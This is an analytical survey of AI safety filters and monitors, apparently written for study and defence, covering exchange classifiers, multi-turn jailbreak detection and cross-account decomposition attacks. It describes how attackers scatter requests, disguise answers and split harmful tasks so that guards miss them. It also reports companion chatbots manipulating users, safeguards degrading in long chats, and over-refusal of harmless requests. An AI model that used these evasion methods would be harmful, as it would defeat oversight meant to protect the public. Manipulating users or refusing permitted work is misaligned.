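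Because a single high score is enough to trigger the filter, each token is another chance for a false alarm. If errors on different tokens were independent, an operator who wanted to block no more than 0.1% of harmless 500-token responses could allow only about one false alarm per 500,000 tokens. In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so the requirement is less strict. Qwen reports that the streaming version performs only slightly worse than the one that judges complete text.

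A filter that checks a response as it is generated may also flag a false claim about vaccines before the response explains why the claim is false. If the filter ran on the finished response, it could evaluate the claim and the explanation together.

Streaming filters are awkward to train with labels that describe complete responses. Two responses may share a harmless opening, but only one becomes dangerous later. Ordinary training then pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Developers can label individual tokens instead, which takes more work, or adjust the training to give the opening little weight.

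### Anthropic's exchange classifier

An exchange classifier judges a response as the model writes it, together with the input that prompted it. Qwen3Guard-Stream is one example, and Anthropic has published the most detailed account of why a company would switch to this design. Anthropic's earlier system (Sharma et al., 2025) used one classifier for the input and another that read only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair of classifiers.

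In the first kind of attack, an attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking input and had the model put them together, so the input classifier had to detect a request that didn't appear in any one place. In the second, the attacker had the model write its answer in disguised language, for example by replacing sensitive terms with harmless ones. A classifier that reads only the response can recognise some disguises, such as standard encodings, but it has the same limit as any single-message filter when the disguise makes sense only alongside the input.

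These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4, the Anthropic model in this test, normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker would get worse information, but the gap between the two figures suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the input, so the test doesn't show how much those disguises would reduce accuracy.

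The exchange classifier replaces both old classifiers. It first reads the prompt alone. Then, as the model generates a response, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens along with the conversation that led to it. It stores its processing of the prompt so it doesn't have to repeat that work for each batch.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic took the kind of classifier they had trained to read inputs and let it keep reading into the response, which required no new training method. They expected this to help against disguised answers and also against requests split into scattered pieces, because the model often starts its response by reassembling the pieces. The reassembled text tends to resemble a coded message, which the classifier had already learned to block.

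### The red-team comparison

To compare the two designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack them. Each tester looked for a technique that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against lists of key points, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half of what an unguarded model's answer did. A technique that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

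| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model under protection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Classifier that reads the response | Smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Techniques that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
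| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Testers found vulnerabilities about 2.1 times as often in the old system as in the new one (the paper's introduction gives 2.2). In the old system, testers took an average of 27 hours, by their own estimates, to find a technique that worked on all eight questions. They found only one such technique in the new system, and it took 100 hours.

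These counts are too small to show that the exchange classifier is better. Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and at the old system's rate they would have found about four. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about 25% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the old rate to the new one runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could be far more robust than the old system or only half as robust.

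Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if every query were an independent attempt. A tester may send thousands of queries while refining one idea, and a few skilled people may find most of the vulnerabilities. The number of queries also depends partly on the classifiers. Anthropic counted only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes, so a classifier that refuses more often would bring more users into the count.

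The protected models also differed, which complicates the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. But Opus 4 might have refused more of the attacks on its own, which would have made the exchange classifier look better. Or it might have followed complicated instructions better and given more detailed disguised answers, which would have made the classifier look worse.

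A more serious problem is that the two systems used different models to read the response. The old output classifier was smaller than Haiku, and switching to Haiku made the new system about 50% more expensive. Any improvement might have come from the larger model rather than the added context. A Haiku-sized classifier that read only the response would have separated the two explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

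The exchange classifier does not seem to have gained its robustness by refusing more. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the new one refused a smaller share of real traffic. The real-traffic figures come from the first week after each system's launch, so the two systems handled different traffic.

Later results also suggest that filters are more robust when they judge whole exchanges. Anthropic tested two more systems of this kind that use less compute. Testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the first and one in 198,000 queries to the second. Together, the three exchange-based systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the old design, testers would find eight or fewer about 4% of the time. But by then Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions, changed the bounties and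 retrained the classifiers on newer models, so context is only one of several possible reasons for the improvement.

Anthropic already has the data for a cleaner test. Cunningham and colleagues compared other classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. They could run one classifier on the responses from those exchanges, with and without the inputs, and measure how many more attacks it catches with the inputs at the same false positive rate.

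## Harm that builds up over many turns

A filter can pass every message in a conversation that is harmful as a whole. A user may begin with an innocent question and make each request slightly worse than the last, or collect pieces of information that are dangerous only together. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation and defines it precisely enough to test for.

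### What counts as accumulated risk

Here a turn is one user message with the model's reply. Let g be any risk score computed from one turn alone, and G a score that also takes the earlier turns into account. A conversation with turns t₁ to tₙ has accumulated risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The conversation as a whole violates the safety policy.
2. Every turn scores below the threshold by itself: max{g(t₁), …, g(tₙ)} < τ.
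3. The score with history reaches its own threshold at some turn: max{G(t₁), G(t₂ | t₁), …, G(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)} ≥ θ.

The second condition depends on the filter, so the same conversation can have accumulated risk for a weak single-turn filter but not for a strong one. The third condition is too weak because it requires only that a suitable G exists, and a G that flags every conversation would qualify. A useful G must also keep harmless conversations below θ.

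Risk can build up in several ways. In gradual escalation, each request goes a little further than the one before, and the model's earlier answers make the next step seem natural. A user can also ask for fragments of something the model would refuse to provide whole, and perhaps ask it to combine them at the end. In other cases, the user asks for harmless-looking facts about a private person until the answers together identify that person or make them easy to find. Mishra and colleagues also include planted instructions, which a user places early in the conversation so that later answers rely on them.

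A filter needs different evidence in each case. For escalation, it has to check whether the requests are becoming more harmful. For fragments, it has to check whether the answers add up to something harmful. For personal details, it has to track what the model has disclosed about each person.

### Why adding up the scores is not enough

Trajectory scoring measures the risk of a conversation so far, not just its latest turn. After each turn, the filter updates its record of the conversation and computes a score from it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can ask what the user is trying to do, switch to a more cautious model or end the conversation.

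The simplest record is a single number. Suppose the filter adds each turn's score to a running total that fades by a fifth each time:

Rₜ = 0.8Rₜ₋₁ + gₜ, with R₀ = 0.

An invented conversation of five turns might go like this:

| Turn | Score alone (g) | Running score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a single-turn filter passes all five turns. The running score crosses the threshold at turn 3 and ends at 0.99.

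A chemistry student revising for an exam could ask five questions about hazardous reactions that get the same five scores as the attacker's. The running score would also be the same, so the filter would flag the student. A maximum, an average or a slope would be identical too, so no rule based only on the scores can separate the student from the attacker. The filter has to read the content to tell whether the answers are dangerous in combination.

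Running totals also make longer conversations more likely to be flagged. If every turn scores g, R climbs towards g / (1 − 0.8), or 5g. If every turn scored a mild 0.12, the conversation would cross the 0.5 threshold at turn 9. The operator could raise the threshold or make old turns fade faster, but would then be more likely to miss slow escalation.

Mishra and colleagues tried a more informative sum, which combined how far the conversation had moved from its opening topic, how much the model had disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether the model was refusing less often. They tested it on 240 machine-generated conversations of eight turns each, half of them harmful and half harmless but on similar topics. The AUROC was 0.598, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless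 ones.

The sum did very well on escalation and fragments, but ranked most of the personal-details conversations the wrong way round. The harmless versions asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the harmful ones asked about invented private people. The name-detection software found more names in the harmless versions, and it counted disclosures without assessing whether they mattered.

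### Models that learn from whole conversations

A learned trajectory model replaces the fixed formula with one fitted to labelled conversations. Mishra and colleagues' version, CRA-Net, is a small recurrent network that keeps a summary of the earlier turns and updates it at each new one. It receives eight numbers for every turn: the three signals above, the length of the reply, the turn's position, the number of newly mentioned names, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the turn's own risk score. Training treats every turn of a harmful conversation as harmful, but weights errors on later turns more heavily because the evidence should be clearer by then.

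CRA-Net's AUROC on the same 240 conversations was 0.993. Some of that score came from recognising stock phrases, because the researchers had generated the conversations from a small set of templates. After GPT-4o-mini rephrased the templates, a retrained CRA-Net scored 0.829. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and rephrased versions.

Unfamiliar kinds of attack were a bigger problem. When the researchers left all the personal-details conversations out of training, CRA-Net rated every harmless conversation of that kind as more likely to be harmful than every harmful one. Training on more kinds of attack helped somewhat. On the rephrased data, the average AUROC across the original three kinds, each left out of training in turn, rose from 0.38 to 0.59 when the model trained on four other kinds instead of two.

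CRA-Net also never reads the words, so the chemistry student's problem remains for any two conversations that produce the same eight numbers at each turn. Hierarchical attention avoids this by keeping the text. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two levels. The first level encodes each turn separately, producing one vector that summarises the turn and one for each token. The second level compares the summaries of all the turns, taking into account their order and who wrote them, and can also use individual tokens from any turn. It then estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, meaning an attempt, successful or not, to manipulate the model into breaking its rules.

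For 24 turns of 256 tokens, encoding each turn separately cuts the number of token comparisons per layer from about 37.7 million to about 1.6 million, because each token is compared only with tokens in its own turn. But the detector keeps only the latest 24 turns, so it can't use anything the user disclosed before then.

On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The paper reports F1 scores of 0.939 for the detector and 0.869 for Claude, but Claude's reported precision and recall imply 0.840, so the detector's lead is larger than stated. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on almost 99,000 conversations, which included many of the same attack strategies.

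Hu and colleagues also replaced the second level with a simple average of the turn summaries. Recall fell to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose to 4.6%, probably because an average dilutes the few turns that reveal an attack. Averaging also discards the order of the turns, but the AUROC was still 0.960, compared with 0.987 for the full detector, so most of these conversations were easy to rank without that information.

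Many of the conversations may not involve accumulated risk in the strict sense. In one group of test conversations, each chat is innocent except for a single hostile message, which a single-turn filter might catch. Fragmented tasks, by contrast, made up only 2,095 of the 48,339 jailbreaks in training. The overall scores therefore give little idea of how well the detector handles conversations in which every turn looks harmless.

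### When counting turns is enough

A detector can appear to recognise escalation when it has only learned that harmful conversations are longer. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a public collection of attacks on language models. In the version they used, all 750 gradual escalations had three user turns, and all 1,050 comparison conversations had one. Counting turns was therefore enough to get a perfect AUROC of 1.0. The weighted sum of three signals scored 0.9999, although it was barely better than chance on conversations of equal length.

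Many of the comparison conversations were also harmful, because they were direct attacks in a single message. GPT-4o-mini, which read the full text, scored only 0.659. It probably recognised the direct attacks as harmful, which this test counted as a mistake.

To remove the difference in length, the researchers compared the escalations with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user turns. The weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083, so it usually ranked the ordinary chat as riskier than the escalation. People chatting normally jump between subjects, while an attacker may stay on one, so measuring distance from the opening topic gave ordinary chats higher risk scores. In an earlier check, a threshold set on the original CoSafe data had flagged all 120 ordinary conversations.

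Conversation length could also explain one of Hu and colleagues' findings. Their detector gave the 21st turn about 16 times as much attention in jailbreaks as in safe conversations, which they interpret as a learned sensitivity to late escalation. But the ratio would also be high if a larger share of the jailbreaks than of the safe conversations reached turn 21, because shorter conversations have no 21st turn to attend to. Comparing conversations of equal length would distinguish between the two explanations.

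### Escalations written by people

Mishra and colleagues then tested several detectors on the 750 CoSafe escalations and 222 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users. Every conversation had three user turns. CRA-Net had been trained only on machine-generated conversations, and the two guard models had no extra training.

| Detector | Input | AUROC | 95% interval |
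|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | Full text | 0.695 | 0.643 to 0.741 |
| CRA-Net | Eight numbers per turn | 0.919 | 0.890 to 0.943 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Full text | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.000 |

Llama Guard's score of 0.996 on the machine-generated conversations did not predict how badly it would do here. Its size doesn't explain the poor result, since the Qwen3Guard model was smaller. Two filters that both accept a full conversation can differ widely in how well they judge it.

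These results don't prove that Qwen3Guard can detect accumulated risk. None of the baselines was a content filter that read each turn alone, so it is unclear how many of the 750 escalations meet the second condition of the definition. If the last request in a conversation was openly harmful, Qwen3Guard could have flagged it without using the first two. It may also have distinguished the attacks from ordinary shared chats by topic, because ordinary chats seldom concern dangerous subjects. A harder test would include harmless three-turn conversations on the same topics as the attacks, such as the student's chemistry questions.

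A classifier can also have a high AUROC but a badly placed threshold. CRA-Net usually scored the human-written attacks higher than the ordinary chats, but with the threshold the researchers had set on machine-generated conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the chats. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks would have wrongly flagged 16% of the chats.

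A filter can also make the opposite error and flag harmless conversations. In another experiment, with five kinds of attack in the training data, a threshold set on machine-generated conversations made CRA-Net flag 80% of 1,000 ordinary chats. An operator would have to set the threshold on conversations from its own service. The paper's table also lists a false positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard at 90% recall, but that can't be right, because an AUROC of 0.997 implies a rate of at most about 3%.

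### Detecting harm before the conversation ends

A useful alarm also has to come early enough. Hu and colleagues define the detection time as the first turn at which the risk score reaches the threshold:

t̂ = min{t : pₜ ≥ τ},

where pₜ is the estimated probability of a jailbreak given the conversation up to turn t. If the score never reaches the threshold, t̂ is infinite. Their published results, however, are for conversations up to the last user message, so they don't show how early the detector would have raised an alarm.

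Mishra and colleagues measure timing as the number of turns left when the score first crosses the threshold. On the original eight-turn conversations, CRA-Net raised the alarm an average of 1.8 turns before the end, and the variant trained to ignore the kind of attack did so 3.7 turns before the end. But the variant also flagged 29% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net.

A filter that flagged every conversation at turn 1 would have the best possible detection time, so timing comparisons are fair only between filters with the same false positive rate. An early alarm also isn't always justified, because the opening turns of a fragmented request may contain no good reason to flag the conversation, and many other people will ask the same questions.

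Miah and colleagues' method, TRACE, trains the model that writes the replies to judge the conversation as well. Before each answer, the model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, such as gradual escalation, claims of authority or a task split into parts. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and the best case for a harmful one, and scores each for plausibility. It uses these to assign a risk level from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers normally, answers cautiously or refuses. Considering both readings is meant to stop the model from refusing merely because a topic sounds dangerous.

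They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to do this and attacked it with seven automated methods that spread a harmful request over several turns. They also measured how often it fully answered harmless requests on sensitive topics:

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted for several turns | 55.1% | 90.3% |
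| STAIR, trained to reason about safety | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

TRACE detected at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of the attack conversations at turn 1 and 85% by turn 7. Over the same turns, its refusal rate rose to 76%. Some of that increase may be due to selection, because several of the attack methods stop once they succeed, so the conversations that reach turn 7 may include a larger share in which the model was already resisting.

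Much of TRACE's advantage over STAIR comes from the attacks used in its training. Two of the seven attack methods tested were new to TRACE. One succeeded 20.0% of the time against TRACE and 24.2% against STAIR. The other succeeded 19.2% of the time against TRACE and 20.0% against STAIR, a difference of one harmful goal out of 120. TRACE's clearer advantage on these unfamiliar attacks is that it refused fewer harmless requests than STAIR, which refused nearly half of them.

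Those harmless requests were single prompts, though. TRACE almost never found signs of manipulation in harmless multi-turn conversations, but the paper doesn't report refusal rates for long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, where trajectory scoring is most likely to misclassify curiosity as escalation.

### Companion chatbots

Harm can also build up when nobody is trying to get forbidden information. In companion apps, the harm may lie in how the invented friend or partner treats the user. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CompanionSafe*, using 1,300 combinations of a user, a companion and a situation. One language model played the user and another played the companion. A third read the conversation and judged whether the companion had behaved harmfully, for example by encouraging self-harm or manipulating the user.

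The researchers ran every combination as separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Across ten companion models, the average share of unsafe conversations rose with length:

| Turns | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80% |
| 3 | 19.71% |
| 5 | 25.08% |
| 7 | 28.14% |

In the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 83.58% of the failures began after the first reply. A single-turn test would therefore miss most of them.

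A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so the total share of unsafe conversations can rise even if later turns are no more dangerous than earlier ones. The published percentages imply that about 5% of the seven-turn conversations first became unsafe at turn 1. Among those still safe, the rate was about 6% per turn at turns 2 and 3, nearly 5% at turns 4 and 5, and 3% at turns 6 and 7. The risk of a first failure therefore fell after the early turns, perhaps because the situations most likely to cause a failure had already caused one.

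The first reply was also unsafe about twice as often in the one-turn conversations as in the seven-turn ones. A simulated user with only one message may have had to provoke the companion immediately. The simulated users had instructions to press for a particular failure, so these percentages don't estimate how often companions harm real users.

The unsafe share also varied widely around the average. At seven turns, it was 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.6 Luna did worst on infidelity, with an average of 27%, although people may reasonably disagree about whether an unfaithful fictional partner is a safety problem.

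Guard models were particularly poor at detecting disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, which Liao and colleagues call relational harms. Even when given a list of these categories, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero on all four, as did Qwen3Guard. These filters were trained to detect dangerous information and abusive language, and a companion chatbot can discourage someone from seeing friends without using either.

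Liao and colleagues trained their own guard model on the failures. For each unsafe conversation, they labelled the text up to and including the first harmful reply as unsafe, and the text before that reply as safe. The model classified the type of harm much better than existing guards. Its F1 scores were 0.78 for control and 0.76 for infidelity, but only 0.24 for disregard.

The guard is less impressive at separating safe from unsafe replies. Its F1 was 0.775, but 528 of the 857 test items were unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would score 0.762. All the safe examples also came from conversations that later became unsafe. The test therefore measures whether the guard can find the point where a conversation becomes unsafe, but not how often it would interrupt a conversation that stays safe throughout.

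### People in distress

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also said its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so it let through content it should have blocked.

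These are separate faults. Lowering a classifier's threshold might block more dangerous replies, but it wouldn't stop the model from responding less safely as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI gave no figures for how often either fault occurred.

The statement came out while the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, was suing the company. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in his conversations with ChatGPT and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, a figure Fortune (2025) also reported. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. According to the complaint, the number of flagged messages grew from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. As Tech Policy Press describes the allegations, the chatbot still continued to engage with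 him throughout.

OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the teen's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that lawsuits by several families were still before a San Francisco court in late 2026.

If the complaint's figures are right, some messages scored very high by themselves, so this case does not fit Mishra and colleagues' definition of accumulated risk. The single-message classifier had detected signs of a crisis. The system seems to have lacked a rule that connected the flags and triggered a stronger response as they became more frequent. Even a weekly count of flags would have shown at least a sixfold rise.

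Counting flags is easier to justify here than in the chemistry example because a false alarm can do less harm. Someone wrongly thought to be in crisis might receive only a gentle question or an offer of support, while a student wrongly suspected of planning an attack is refused an answer. False alarms would still matter if the response were to alert a parent or the police, and people who are grieving, recovering or writing about suicide may produce many flagged messages.

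OpenAI has since reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). According to The Decoder, the company also reported more than 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations.

Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further training to connect earlier signs of distress with later requests. In tests on long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company didn't publish the starting rates. The October rate was above 95% and couldn't have risen by half, so the later tests must have been harder or different in kind. Both sets of results come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and the later tests used conversations designed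 to resemble high-risk situations.

The 2026 update also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and restricts them to serious safety concerns. They can help when a person reveals an intention in one chat and asks a dangerous question in another.

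## Harmful tasks divided among separate conversations

OpenAI's safety summaries can help only if an earlier conversation contained a warning sign. A user who decomposes a harmful task can spread its parts over several conversations so that none contains a warning sign.

Suppose a user splits a harmful task among three conversations. A filter that scores each conversation separately can't distinguish any of them from a student's identical conversation. Tracking escalation within a conversation doesn't help, because each one can be short and show none.

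*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the Las Vegas attack of January 2025, in which a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel. One person died and seven were injured. According to press reports cited in the paper, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Recreational shooters ask such questions too. The case shows how ordinary an attacker's queries can look, but it is weak evidence about splitting harmful tasks across conversations. The paper doesn't establish that he divided his questions deliberately or asked them in separate conversations, and he could probably have found the answers with a search engine.

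### How much a guarded model adds

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has two models. One is capable but guarded, and refuses harmful requests. The other is weaker and has no safeguards, so it will attempt any task but often fails. The attacker asks the guarded model only for harmless-looking parts and leaves the rest to the weaker one. If r is the share of harmful tasks completed correctly, uplift is the difference that the guarded model makes:

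Δ = r_attack − r_weak,

where r_weak is the weak model's rate alone. If the weak model can already do a task, there is little uplift to measure, however dangerous the task is.

The researchers therefore needed questions that weak models fail and safety-trained models refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite exam-style biology questions to make them more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates. Three capable models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. The researchers kept 50 that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. They then measured how often different attacks obtained the right answer:

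| Guarded model | Asked directly | Multi-turn attack | Best single-turn attack | Strongest decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct question. Gemini answered nearly two-thirds of the questions when asked directly, and other attacks worked better on it than decomposition did.

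GPT-5's direct score is far below what guessing would achieve because refusals count as wrong answers. If each question has four options, as in the exam collection the questions came from, guessing gets 25% right. On that assumption, the multi-turn attack on GPT-5 did worse than guessing, and decomposition gave an uplift of about 26 points over guessing, compared with 49 over the direct score.

Fifty questions is also a small sample. The paper gives a margin of 2.2 points for GPT-5's 50.6%, but the choice of questions alone could add a standard error of up to 7 points. Picking an option is easier than producing a working procedure, so the scores may overstate the practical help. But each attack was limited to 12 queries to the guarded model per question, and a patient attacker could send more.

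The choice of weak model matters even more. The correct answers were those on which three models agreed, and anyone can download two of those models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. An attacker able to run either would not have needed GPT-5 for these questions, but the study measured uplift over Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from 2024. Brown and colleagues reply that a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise, and that a company's service may still offer speed or tools that the attacker lacks. Their results are good evidence that decomposition gets past refusals, but they don't show how much danger it adds for an attacker with the best downloadable model.

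### Divided tasks for agents

Agents are language models that use software tools, so a divided task can end in altered records or stolen files as well as answers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents working with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or falsifying audit records. The tasks have an average of six subtasks.

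The researchers showed three guard models every subtask without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. On a sample of 150, human labels agreed with the guards' at least 94% of the time, so the guards mostly classified the isolated subtasks correctly. If a guard had an independent 3% chance of flagging each subtask, it would flag at least one in 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶). An operator might catch a few more tasks by investigating every flag, but most tasks would pass without being flagged.

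The agents' own refusals followed the same pattern. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When they received the subtasks separately, with the conversation history cleared each time, they refused at least one subtask in only 6% to 17% of the tasks. They fully completed 43% to 68% of the tasks this way, up from at most 2.8%. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the tools.

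Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small model without safeguards, and it completed none of them. They don't report giving it the subtasks, which are much easier. Without that comparison, DecompBench can't show uplift in the sense of the biology benchmark, because the small model might have completed some of the divided tasks too. The subtasks also all acted on the same simulated systems, so an organisation that logs changes to its own databases and files could connect the subtasks even if the filter did not.

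*Magnet* (2026) compares requests made in one turn, over many turns and in many separate sessions. For some models, dividing the task did not meaningfully raise the success rate. The comparison between many turns and many sessions is the most useful one here, because it isolates what a monitor loses when it can't connect the sessions. The paper also distinguishes refusals from failures caused by lost context, since a model may do badly on a fragment because it lacks the rest of the task.

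### Keeping a record of each user

Stateful monitoring records a user's queries across conversations and judges them together. The simplest version stores the user's latest queries, up to the length a classifier can read. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when about half of the queries were harmful, but that a large number of harmless queries pushed the harmful ones out of the record.

Their alternative stores the 30 queries with the highest individual risk scores, however old they are. Whenever the user sends a new query, a model reads the stored ones, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign. If the model labels the user harmful, the system denies that user's later requests.

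| Model | What it judges | AUROC on divided tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | One prompt | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | One prompt | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | Stored prompts | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One prompt | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | Stored prompts | 0.86 |

The record helped the larger general-purpose model much more than the guard model, perhaps because connecting many queries takes more reasoning than recognising one bad query. For comparison, the trained Llama Guard scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreak prompts, which try to get the whole harmful answer at once.

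Brown and colleagues don't give one false positive rate for these detectors, but report that diluting harmful queries with harmless ones significantly raised the rate for all of them. The AUROC allows a rough estimate if we assume that the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width. The best detector would then catch about 21% of harmful users at a false positive rate of 1%. To catch 90%, it would wrongly flag about 40% of harmless users. That is far too many to block automatically, though the score could still help investigators decide which accounts to examine. The test may be harder than ordinary traffic because its harmless prompts were also fragments of biology questions.

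The design can also miss the most innocent-looking parts of a divided task, because it records a query only if that query looks suspicious alone. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) instead proposes retrieving earlier queries that share an underlying goal with the new one, even if the wording differs. It presents this as a way to select cases for review, not as a finished defence, and notes that nobody outside the AI companies can estimate how common such attacks are.

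### Looking across accounts

Keeping a record for each user does little to catch an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) presents a monitor that compares activity across accounts in real time. In the paper's simulated attack, a weak model solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises on its own, but solved 37% to 40% of them by directing stronger agents that did not know the full objective.

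The monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each new request and the conversation around it.
2. The system converts the text into a vector and places it in a cluster with similar activity from other accounts.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If the new request looks suspicious, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, the system sends the top entries to a language model.
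4. That model decides whether they belong to one harmful campaign, and the system allows or refuses the new request.

Comparing a request with cluster averages is much cheaper than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay. The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and compared the monitor with one that read each conversation alone:

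| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts clearly helped, but false alarms would still be a serious problem. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. A real service has a much larger share of harmless traffic, and the researchers report that the monitor's advantage narrows when that traffic becomes very large. The recall figures also use a lenient standard, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful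 requests, even though the attacker might still finish the task.

For two months, six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user identities. They found that different wording could scatter one attack among several clusters, and that ambiguous entries stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught some people who were trying ordinary jailbreaks and hadn't divided a task, because they tended to reuse variants of the same attempt under different identities.

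### Changing accounts and providers

The cross-account monitor works only when the parts of an attack resemble each other. When they don't, and the service can't tell that several accounts belong to one person, even a better model cannot distinguish the attack from unrelated requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing two situations. In one, three strangers each ask for a different part of a task. In the other, one attacker asks for the same parts through three accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. The service's logs are identical in both situations, so any monitor that relies on them must treat the two alike.

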